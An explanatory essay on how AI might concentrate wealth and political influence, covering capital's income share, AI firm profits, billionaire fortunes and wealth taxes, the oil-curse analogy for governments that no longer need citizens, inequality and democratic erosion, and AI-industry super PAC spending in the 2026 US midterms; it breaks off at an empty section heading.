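Whether capital's share rises depends partly on how easily machines can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model:

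Capital's share ÷ labour share = A × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

A depends on technology. When σ is below 1, extra machines add little without extra people to run them, so the return on capital falls quickly as capital accumulates. If capital's share starts at 40% and σ is 0.5, doubling the capital per worker cuts that share to 25%. If σ is 2, the same doubling raises the share to 49%, and a twelvefold increase in capital per worker raises it to about 70%. AI could also increase A by letting machines take over tasks that only people could do before, which would raise capital's share sooner.

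Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that σ has been below 1 in the past but that advanced AI and robotics will push it above 1. They support the claim about the past with a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. They also assume that machines will eventually do all work, though they don't predict when. Capital's share of income would then approach 100%, and income would become at least as unequal as wealth. On the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything), American income inequality is 0.42 before redistribution and wealth inequality is 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to end up above 0.75, because the poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, which would gain little from automation.

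The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital's share of income can rise without approaching 100%. Labour's share would vanish only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if investors found it worthwhile to keep adding capital forever. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because existing chips quickly become obsolete, and investors need a higher return to cover the loss. Investors might therefore stop adding capital when its share reaches 60% or 70%.

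Albrecht makes a good objection to Trammell and Patel's most extreme conclusion, but it weakens the four-step argument much less, because a rise to 70% would be enough to produce the change in the invented example.

### Lasting profits for a few firms

Even if capital receives a larger share of income, AI companies might not become especially rich. If many firms sold equally good models, competition would push prices down towards costs, and most of the benefit would go to the people and businesses that use AI.

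In his 2026 speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr summarises a 2025 paper by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra on why AI might not broadly raise living standards. AI depends on data, computing power and improvements to models, and a firm that already has a lot of these can get more out of each. Barr adds that companies can use AI to develop better AI, which could give the leaders an unprecedented advantage. He treats this as one possible scenario. In another, competition turns AI into a cheap commodity that start-ups can use as easily as large companies can.

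Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the second scenario more plausible. Even if they are somewhat worse than the best models, they limit what a leading company can charge for ordinary tasks. But if open models make it hard to profit from selling AI, the profits may go to suppliers instead, because every developer still needs chips. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had earned $65.3 billion in one quarter, on revenue that had doubled in a year. About 93% of that revenue came from data centres, so Nvidia's profit is among the figures most clearly due to AI. That profit may not last, since high profits attract competitors.

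### Returns that compound

Automation can make existing owners richer even if nobody has a monopoly. In a model by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019), automation raises the return on wealth, which benefits people in proportion to what they own, while wages may stagnate.

Inequality grows further if the rich save more or earn higher returns. Suppose the wealth of the richest 1% grows by 6% a year and everyone else's grows by 4%. After 30 years, the richest 1% would own 49% of the capital instead of 35%. If capital's share of income had also reached 70%, they would receive 37% of all income.

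Trammell and Patel think the rich will probably earn better returns, because the fastest-growing firms are often private and closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Jennifer Harris made a similar point about AI in a New York Times essay excerpted in New Savanna's *How long can democracy withstand the assault of AI?* (2026). By April 2026, investors had put more than $150 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly through venture capital, private equity and foreign governments' investment funds, which few ordinary savers can join.

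According to Gabriel Zucman's slides in *We Need to Tax Billionaires* (2026), the wealth of the world's richest 0.0001% has grown by 7.5% a year in real terms since 1987, compared with 2.5% for the average adult. The people in this group change over time, so these figures don't measure how fast old fortunes grow. When a successful founder replaces an heir on the list, the group's wealth grows even if the heir's fortune does not. Trammell and Patel see new founders as a check on inherited wealth today, but they expect that check to disappear if AI replaces entrepreneurs.

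Compounding could also widen the gap between countries. Trammell and Patel draw on Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2021), who pointed out that poor countries have grown quickly by putting underused workers to better use. If machines can do the same work, a country's income will depend more on how much capital it already has.

### How the gains could spread

Many ordinary people own shares through pensions and savings accounts. According to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), stocks made up a record 33% of US household wealth at the end of 2025. But stock ownership is very unequal. Inequality.org's *Wealth Inequality* reports that the richest 1% own 50% of stocks and mutual funds, up from 40% in 2002. Trammell and Patel note that 42% of Americans owned no stock in 2022. So pensions can make millions of people somewhat richer from AI without narrowing the wealth gap much.

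Lower prices would help people who own nothing. In *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low* (McGeever, 2026), Tiffany Wilding, an economist at the investment firm Pimco, says AI could reduce prices in health care and business services, so that real incomes rise even if wages don't rise much. Her point is a strong reply to the fear that AI will impoverish most people, but a weaker reply to the four-step argument, because cheaper health care wouldn't reduce the money a billionaire has for politics.

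Forecasts of which occupations are vulnerable to AI also differ widely, according to *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026). Barr describes an experiment in which AI cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40% and raised quality by 18%, with the biggest gains among those who had done worst without it. Barr also reports little evidence so far that AI has displaced workers across the economy, though it may have made some jobs harder for young people to enter.

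Wages could become more equal if AI mainly helps weaker workers or replaces well-paid ones. Wealth could still become less equal, because the gains from replacing a highly paid lawyer could go to shareholders. Forecasts of capital's future share of income differ, which is a reason to distrust precise predictions but not a reason to expect a small rise rather than a large one.

### The falling labour share

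Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a different measure, which covers businesses and counts some self-employment income as pay. That measure fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026).

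Most of this decline happened before AI could have caused it. By the first measure, the share fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Briefly's *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*. Researchers usually blame older technology, globalisation and weaker unions. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Audoly, Guerin and colleagues, 2026) found that the drop since the pandemic followed similar patterns to earlier ones.

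Some of the decline in the labour share may not be a loss to workers. Jared Bernstein's *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* describes research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that attributes about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share since 2000 to business owners, such as doctors and consultants, reporting their pay as profit to reduce their taxes. Income has also moved to people who are neither workers nor shareholders. ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers Declining Share of Income* (2026) notes that rental income, which includes the rent homeowners would earn by letting their homes, grew by 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew by 68%.

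The labour share's latest fall, from 51.4% to 49.6%, took one year. At the average pace since 1980, it would have taken about twelve. AI may have contributed, although quarterly figures are noisy and the government revises them. Nvidia's latest quarterly profit, annualised, equals about 0.8% of US output. If that profit doubled over the past year along with revenue, the increase would equal about 0.4% of output, compared with a fall of 1.8 percentage points in the labour share. The comparison is rough because some of Nvidia's profit may not count as American income and other companies also profit from AI.

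AI spending can also lower the labour share before anyone makes a profit. Gross domestic income counts the depreciation of equipment as part of capital's share. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so companies that buy a lot of them raise capital's share even if their owners get no richer.

Causes other than AI also affected the labour share in 2026. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, said in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) that pay was flat or falling slightly after inflation, which high oil prices had pushed up. He attributed the productivity gains behind record profit margins mainly to older automation, cost-cutting and investment, and said they largely predated the AI boom. The labour share is therefore weak evidence that AI has already moved much income from workers to owners, though the past year fits that prediction better than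 earlier years did.

### The largest fortunes

The link to AI is clearer in the wealth of technology billionaires. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) uses Forbes data and company filings to estimate that California's billionaires were worth $2,055 billion at the end of 2025, up from $843 billion three years earlier. Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia account for more than half of the increase. The paper links these gains to the AI boom, which drove up the share prices of all three companies.

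They did not estimate how much smaller the fortunes would have been without AI. Google and Meta also make a lot of money from advertising, and the comparison begins just after a slump in technology shares, which makes the growth look larger. The trend began before the boom. Since 1982, the real wealth of the richest 0.0002% of Californian families has grown by 8.5% a year, while average family income has grown by 1.4%.

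Zucman's best-known recent figure is harder to attribute to AI. He told Harris that 19 American households had gained $1.8 trillion in two years. An earlier analysis by Zucman, which Quartz (2025) reported, found that the richest 19 households' share of national wealth grew from 1.2% in 2023 to 1.8% in 2024, after taking more than 40 years to grow from 0.1% to 1.2%. The group includes Zuckerberg, but also the investors Warren Buffett and Stephen Schwarzman, who did not make their fortunes in AI. The $1.8 trillion is the total gain of the richest households during the AI boom, whatever its source.

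Still, the four-step argument requires only that AI add to existing inequality. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Paul Krugman (2026) argues that, unless its effects provoke pushback, AI will do more harm because it is arriving when wealth and political influence are already so unequal.

### Paper wealth and political money

Most of these gains are on paper. A private company's valuation is usually the price per share in its most recent share sale, multiplied by the total number of shares. If a company sells 2% of itself for $10 billion, it is valued at $500 billion. A founder who owns 10% has shares worth $50 billion, but has not received any money. The $10 billion goes to the company, which may need all of it for chips.

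To spend their shares on politics, owners have to sell some or borrow against them. Selling a large stake can lower the share price, create a tax bill and reduce the owner's control of the company. A fall in the stock market can also wipe out much of a fortune before its owner spends any of it.

These limits matter a lot for buying another company but very little for influencing an election. One-thousandth of $1.8 trillion is $1.8 billion, which is more than three times what American interest groups gave to campaigns in an election cycle in the 2000s, according to Leech and colleagues. A founder whose $100 billion fortune lost 90% of its value would still have $10 billion.

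Boll and colleagues found that in 2019, 2020 and 2023, Page and Brin sold no Alphabet stock and received no dividends or pay from the company, so they owed no California income tax on the wealth they held in Alphabet shares. Brin still had enough money to contribute to the 2026 campaign against a tax on billionaires.

### Taxes, public funds and pledges

That tax, California's Proposition 40, would have charged billionaires a one-time 5% of most of their wealth, including company shares. Its main purpose was to replace federal health care funding, not to share the gains from AI, but billionaires with technology fortunes would have paid most of it. Boll and colleagues estimated that it could raise about $100 billion, though the estimate depends on how many billionaires would leave the state. Saez had given unpaid advice on the tax's design.

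California voters rejected Prop 40, a tax on billionaires, in November 2026, after opponents outspent supporters by more than 10 to 1, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). The opponents included prominent technology leaders, according to Scripps News' *Billionaires spent big to fight California wealth tax. Voters rejected it* (2026). The union behind the measure plans to try again in 2028.

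This is a clear case of wealthy people spending money to protect their wealth, but the money may not have decided the result. Kaplow (2026) reports in *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats* that opponents warned the tax would drive rich people out of the state, and many voters may have believed this without seeing an advertisement.

Trammell and Patel think a progressive tax on capital would be almost the only way to limit inequality in a fully automated economy. They think it would need international coordination, because robot factories could otherwise move to wherever taxes were lowest. No such global tax exists. Albrecht objects that as long as the economy still needs workers, taxing capital hurts them too, because less investment means less equipment per worker and lower wages. A tax that would do little harm to workers in a fully automated economy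 could therefore lower wages if a government introduced it too early.

Taxes on wages are also a poor substitute if income is moving from workers to owners. Harris cites estimates that each dollar that moves this way reduces tax revenue by 10 to 15 cents. Senator Ron Wyden and Representatives Steve Cohen and Don Beyer have proposed taxing billionaires on gains in the value of their assets even if they don't sell them. Americans for Tax Fairness' *U.S. Billionaires Got $1.5 Trillion Richer in Trump’s First Year* (2026) supports their bill, which had not become law when the group wrote.

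Another idea is for the public to own part of the AI companies and use the returns to fund services or payments to citizens. In April 2026, Harris described this idea as still confined to think tanks. Unlike a one-time tax, public ownership would give the public a share of future gains, but the government would also profit from the companies it regulates and might hesitate to restrict them.

Some owners have promised to share their wealth. Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei, have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, Fortune reported in October 2026 after the company filed to sell shares to the public. They can do this without losing their votes in the company. If they keep these pledges, their fortunes will be much smaller, but the remaining 20% could still fund a great deal of political activity. They would also choose who receives the other 80%, and could give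 some of it to organizations that try to influence AI policy.

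## Whether governments would still depend on their citizens

AI could weaken democratic control even if its owners spent nothing on politics. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and some scholars think this is the main reason governments listen to their citizens. If AI could provide the labor, revenue and military force instead, a government might lose little by ignoring voters, on AI or anything else.

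### The leverage argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Rulers share power because they need what citizens provide, or fear what citizens might do.
2. AI could replace citizens' work, the taxes on that work, and many of the people who staff armies, police forces and government offices.
3. Rulers who neither needed nor feared their citizens would stop sharing power with them.
4. Citizens would then have no means of insisting on decisions about AI, even if they could still vote.

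The idea that rulers share power because they need their citizens is much older than modern AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more inclusive because they relied on their people for money and soldiers. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed a more exact theory based on the fear of revolution. A rich elite can calm an angry crowd by promising to share its wealth, but the elite can break that promise once the crowd goes home. Giving citizens the vote makes the promise believable, because they still have the vote after the threat of revolution has passed.

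In a simple version of their model, a revolution destroys a share μ of national income and citizens divide the rest. The elite's share of income in normal times is θ. If a revolution succeeds with probability p, and citizens get nothing when it fails, they gain on average from revolting when:

p × (1 − μ) > 1 − θ

Suppose a revolution would destroy 30% of income. If the elite receives half of all income, citizens can expect to gain from revolting only if the chance of success is above 71%. If AI raised the elite's share to 80%, a 29% chance would be enough. In this model, concentrated income gives citizens more reason to revolt. AI would remove the threat only if it made revolutions very likely to fail, and that depends more on who or what staffs the army and police than on how many people have jobs. A richer elite would also have more to lose from democracy, and so more reason to pay for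 repression.

Carles Boix argued in *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003) that the rich resist democracy most when inequality is high and they own things that cannot move, such as land or oil, because voters could tax these heavily. Owners of mobile assets have less to fear. AI companies own both kinds, since a model is easy to copy to another country but a data centre has to stay where it is. By Boix's reasoning, owners whose wealth could easily leave might tolerate elections because the winners could do little to them, so democracy would survive but with less control over AI.

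### How AI could remove the leverage

Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI's Economic Peril*, describe a feedback loop in which inequality weakens democracy and weaker democracies adopt policies that increase inequality. They do not assume that AI replaces everyone. The loop resembles the four-step argument, but wealthy people's influence is only one of its causes. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, also list corruption, populism and public discontent, and expect the loop to speed up if AI suddenly displaces many workers.

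*The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, argues that governments build schools, roads and fair courts partly because productive people pay more tax. If AI did the work, spending on people would bring the government no return, and its revenue would come from AI companies instead. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will be taking hold when government revenue looks more like that of Saudi Arabia, which gets 75% from oil. Their prediction is useful because it can be measured, but their warning examples also include Norway, a healthy democracy that gets about 30% of its revenue from oil.

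Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between the control people exercise deliberately, for example by voting, and the influence they have because the state can't function without them. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an official can refuse an illegal order. Even totalitarian states need people to run their security forces. If AI took over these jobs, and also drafted laws and advised politicians, elections could continue while having less and less effect on what the government did.

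This could happen without any ruler planning it. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not, and countries would face similar pressure from military rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their growing wealth to push policy and public opinion towards replacing people, adding to the influence described in the four-step argument.

One suggestion is that people underestimate how much governments' dependence on citizens matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That may be true, but the lack of examples also makes it hard to test how much this dependence matters. The closest real examples are countries whose governments are funded largely by oil.

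### What oil does to democracy

A government with enough oil can fund itself without taxing its people much, and it needs few of them to produce the oil. *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) sums up the expected result as "no taxation, no representation". Political scientists call this the resource curse, a term economists also use for the slow growth of many resource-rich countries.

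Many studies have found that authoritarian countries with more oil are less likely to become democracies. But oil producers may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil, so Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), compared each country with itself over time, using data that began in 1800. They found no resource curse, and concluded that 45 of 53 countries that relied on natural resources had suffered no political harm from them or had even benefited.

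Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They agreed that there was no strong evidence of a curse before then. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries that produced at least $100 worth per person a year. With a threshold of $500, the difference was fivefold. They also pointed out that Haber and Menaldo's 53 countries had no control group. The oil states became slightly more democratic, but other countries made much more progress over the same period.

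Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, a few large foreign companies kept most of the profit from developing countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse contracts, which gave rulers a large income of their own. The explanation fits the timing, but the Cold War ended only about a decade later, and its end helped many countries without oil become democracies.

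Later research mostly supports them. In a 2017 reanalysis, Lall filled in missing data with statistical estimates and also found that oil harmed democracy only after the nationalisations. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries where oil production fell for at least ten years. Fifteen years after production peaked, these countries' democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the general trend, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. This is probably the best evidence of the three, because the timing of a country's oil decline depends heavily on geology, although war and mismanagement can also cut production.

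The research on oil therefore supports the idea that rulers share less power when they need their citizens less. But most of it examines whether dictatorships become democracies, not whether established democracies fail. It also concerns money that goes to governments. If private companies keep most of the profit from AI, their home countries may have more in common with the oil producers of the 1950s, where Andersen and Ross found no clear evidence that oil harmed democracy. The companies could still become too powerful, but studies of oil revenue were not designed to detect that.

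*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI, which could let the public share in the profits, but warns that governments living off such taxes would lose their incentive to look after citizens. It concludes that governments should pass the tax before they lose that incentive. Passing it early would not solve the problem, because the government would still depend on AI companies for its revenue. Giving citizens a legal right to the money might help, if the courts remained strong enough to enforce it.

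*Position* also claims that most people in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty, but Oman is a poor example. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who report that child mortality there fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, which had a similar resource income per person, infant mortality was still 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers of oil-rich countries spend on public welfare when they believe they must do so to stay in power. Omanis became much healthier, but they did not gain control of their government. Generous payments from AI profits could likewise leave people comfortable without giving them any say over AI.

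### Why Norway escaped

Norway was a stable democracy with capable officials, working courts and a critical press long before it discovered oil. It has since saved more than $1.7 trillion of its oil wealth in a public fund, or over $300,000 per person.

Other countries show a similar pattern. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but relatively democratic ones did not. Masi (2024) found that income from concentrated resources weakened governments' ability to raise taxes, except where institutions limited executive power.

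Norway's experience is encouraging for today's democracies, whose institutions are older than the AI industry. But Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and still needs its people to work. It shows that a democracy can survive when the government depends somewhat less on its citizens, though no country has tested what happens when the government hardly depends on them at all.

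### Inequality and democratic erosion

Even a government that still needed its citizens could become less democratic if AI made incomes much more unequal. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) studied 92 democracies between 1995 and 2020. It counted a democracy as eroding if expert ratings indicated that its leaders had weakened the courts or legislature and had also made it harder for voters, journalists or civil society to hold the government to account. It found 23 periods of erosion in 22 countries.

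Their simplest model predicts erosion from income inequality after taxes and benefits, here measured on a Gini scale from 0 to 100:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −4.93 + 0.067 × Gini

Here p is the chance that a country's democracy is eroding in a given year. It is 4% for a country as equal as Sweden (a Gini of 26.4), 8.4% for one as unequal as the United States (38.4), and 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. If AI raised a country's Gini to 50, the formula would give about 17%.

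Periods of erosion lasted nine years on average, so an 8.4% chance of being in one implies only about a 1% chance each year that a new one begins.

The relationship held in more than 100 versions of the analysis, including some that compared each country with itself over time. The share of wealth held by the richest 1% was the best predictor by a small margin. Older democracies were no safer than younger ones. This makes Norway's example a little less reassuring, because its low inequality may have protected it more than its long democratic history did.

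This evidence doesn't prove that inequality causes erosion. Comparing a country with itself over time rules out fixed causes such as geography, but an event such as a financial crisis could still raise inequality and anger voters at the same time. The 1,922 yearly observations contain only 23 periods of erosion, though Rau and Stokes checked that no single case was responsible for the result. They also think it unlikely that erosion causes inequality. Under Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, for example, democracy eroded while incomes became more equal.

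Schechtl (2025) found a similar relationship within the United States. When wealth inequality rose in a state, its democracy score tended to fall, and this association was strongest for the wealth shares of the very richest. All the states have the same federal government, so differences between countries cannot explain the result, but other changes within a state still could.

Rau and Stokes think inequality damages democracy mainly by causing resentment and polarisation. People who feel left behind lose faith in courts and legislatures, and elect leaders who attack those institutions. In their account, voters still have leverage, but by electing such leaders they weaken the institutions that protect it. These leaders might punish AI companies or make deals with them, but either way the public would have less control over the decision.

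### What citizens could still use

People who lose their jobs can still vote. Retired people no longer work, yet politicians compete hard for their support. The comparison is imperfect because pensioners live among workers, and a government that cancelled elections would have to face those workers too. But it shows that a party in a fair election needs votes whether or not the voters have jobs.

Today, a president who refused to leave after losing an election would need soldiers, police and officials to go along with it. If AI systems did their jobs and obeyed whoever controlled them, the winner of the election might not be able to take office. Automating the army and the civil service is therefore more dangerous to democracy than automating accountancy, even if it puts far fewer people out of work. A legislature could require governments to keep people in these jobs, though Kulveit and colleagues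 expect this would put a country at a disadvantage against military rivals.

Governments would also keep their power to tax companies, seize their property and send in the police. These powers are a good reason to doubt that AI companies will overpower the state. They do little to keep the state listening to its citizens, since a government that controlled AI and did not need its people would resemble an oil-rich dictatorship.

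People without jobs might have more time and more reason to protest. Pinckney (2020), in *Curving the Resource Curse*, found that oil seems to suppress major nonviolent movements only at relatively high levels, so a government with some independent income can still face them. But people without jobs cannot strike, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grow. Research on oil states cannot show how well that would work, because their rulers have always had to rely on human police.

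AI companies also need land, electricity and building permits, which the public can refuse, as five Ohio communities did when they voted to ban data centres. People have this leverage whether or not they have jobs, though it is weaker when a company can easily build elsewhere. A town has little say over how a model behaves, but a national government that controlled most of the suitable sites could bargain over that.

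Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose another source of leverage. AI companies need new information from journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users, who could bargain as groups over payment and over how companies may use AI built with that information. But because information is easy to copy, a group of journalists that withheld its articles would gain little if a company could get the same facts from someone else. The bargaining would therefore need wide participation and probably help from governments, including assurance that it did not break competition law.

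For now, citizens have most of their old leverage because governments and companies still depend on their work. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, people won the vote by using a temporary threat to secure a lasting right. Citizens who expect AI to make them less necessary could similarly push for legal limits on automated policing, or a guaranteed share of AI profits, while governments still need them.

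### What surveyed experts think

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. It had three rounds between September and November 2025.

One of the risks was "power centralization", meaning that AI concentrates power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful systems. On average, the experts who rated it gave it an 18% chance (margin of error 12% to 25%) of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions, and an 11% chance if they took practical and affordable ones. The experts expected such precautions to help more with competition between AI developers, lowering that risk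 from 17% to 7%.

The 18% covers more than the collapse of democracy. The survey's examples of catastrophic harm included the global collapse of democracy, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less serious. Its definition of power centralization also included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could have been thinking mainly about economic inequality.

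The number itself may be unreliable. Some of the experts volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be unusually worried about them. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that no historical record exists for estimating this risk. The experts may also have read many of the same arguments, in which case their agreement adds little evidence beyond those arguments.

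The survey is better evidence of experts' priorities. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralization, and only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, so concern about concentrated power is common among people who study AI risks. But the survey did not ask them to distinguish between the ways power might become concentrated, so their answers do not show whether they expect AI companies to buy influence, governments to stop needing their citizens, or both.

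## AI money in the 2026 American elections

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first large test of whether people with money in AI could choose the politicians who would regulate it. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), which uses federal filings up to election day. They lost most of the races in which they spent the most. These losses are hard to interpret because the groups disagreed about regulation and Republicans did badly regardless of who supported them.

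### The two networks

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. It supports light regulation and a single national standard for AI that would preempt state laws (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). It spends money to support Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission.

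Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose it. Public First supports stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic has given millions to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that none of the money is spent on elections.

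White's newsletter, Citation Needed, attributes $37.6 million of spending to Leading the Future's network, so more than half of the $79 million came from other groups, many of which wanted stricter rules. Some outlets give much lower totals because they count different things. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reported just over $29 million in late October, counting only groups that promote AI.

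The $79 million also leaves out Elon Musk, who owns an AI company and gave more than $400 million, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). It is hard to say how much of that had to do with AI. Not all the wealth behind Leading the Future came from AI, either. Andreessen and Horowitz were rich long before the AI boom, so their $50 million shows what people with a stake in AI are willing to spend, but not that AI profits made the spending possible.

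### Donors the public cannot see

Unlike super PACs, nonprofits do not have to name their donors. Leading the Future has a nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, which campaigns against stricter regulation. In April 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Its main super PAC had disclosed only $75.5 million by the end of March (Transformer, *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*). Pledges and gifts to the nonprofit may explain the difference.

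Public First's side is no more open about its donors. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned online tracker, lists $20 million to Public First Action from Anthropic and another $30 million from undisclosed sources.

A super PAC can also delay disclosing its donors by starting late. Building the Future, a pro-data-centre arm of Leading the Future, began advertising in mid-October and spent $2.5 million supporting one Senate candidate. On 1 December, Transformer still showed no donations to it, because the latest figures on its income stopped at 30 September. Voters could find out that it was part of Leading the Future's network, but not who had funded it.

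Another dispute concerns how to describe this money. News reports often present the contest as one between OpenAI and Anthropic, although Brockman gave his own money and Anthropic barred its gifts from being spent on elections. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, notes that Anthropic's contribution could pay only for policy education. Even with this restriction, a group that receives $20 million for education no longer has to pay for education out of its other donations, so it can spend more of those on elections.

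### The model they copied

Leading the Future took its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's top officials, used to advise Fairshake. The strategy is to publicly raise a huge sum, use some of it to punish a few opponents, and give smaller amounts to friendly or potentially friendly candidates in both parties. The advertisements rarely mention the industry behind them. Sledge told The Intercept (2026) that voters don't much like crypto or AI, so the committees advertise on other subjects and count on the winners to remember who helped them.

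Fairshake's most famous target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. Crypto super PACs spent $40 million on his 2024 race. He lost, and Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto company Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

Brown ran again in 2026 and won, although the industry spent $64 million to stop him, 60% more than in 2024. If the industry's money had decided the 2024 race, the larger sum should have defeated him again, unless something else had changed a great deal. The national mood probably decided both races, and Fairshake took the credit for the first. But Fairshake's strategy depends only on legislators believing that its money decided the 2024 race, and for two years they had reason to believe it.

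### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, and was running in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. As Weigel (2025) pointed out in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Bores was far from the front of a crowded field when the attack began, and opposition from a group with $100 million helped him stand out.

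Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts support from all the pro-safety super PACs at $19 million. Bores still lost in June to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. In his victory speech, he told the two big AI companies that he would not take his cues "from either of you".

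Neither network got the result it paid for. Public First failed to show that it could elect a champion of regulation. Leading the Future kept one such champion out of Congress, but another champion of regulation won the seat.

The race is poor evidence of how much spending matters, because AI groups were not the only big spenders. Former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support Lasher, who was already the favourite. Bores might have lost by much more without the $15 million or more spent to support him, and he might never have been a serious candidate without the $8 million spent against him.

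### The retreat to safe seats

After June the networks became much more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries but, by late October, only $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's network had $34 million in cash at that point and ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

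Sledge and the campaign finance researchers he interviewed attribute this caution to public anger about data centres and jobs. That is plausible, but a network trying to choose members of Congress would spend heavily on primaries anyway. In a safe seat, the winner of the dominant party's primary almost always wins the election, and primary voters can't simply choose by party.

The unspent money is a new example of Tullock's puzzle. Leading the Future could have bought far more advertising but chose not to, so a lack of money did not limit it.

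A super PAC can also look powerful by backing candidates who are likely to win anyway. A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that its network had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the network's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If they had lost all 18, the network's win rate would still have been 80%.

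These gifts may still buy influence. Sledge suggested that the donors may want a few friends in Congress, where a small number of members can be enough to stop a bill. A grateful incumbent in a safe seat is also likely to stay there for many years. Testing whether the gifts buy influence would require tracking what the recipients do in office rather than whether they win elections.

### Who won the competitive races

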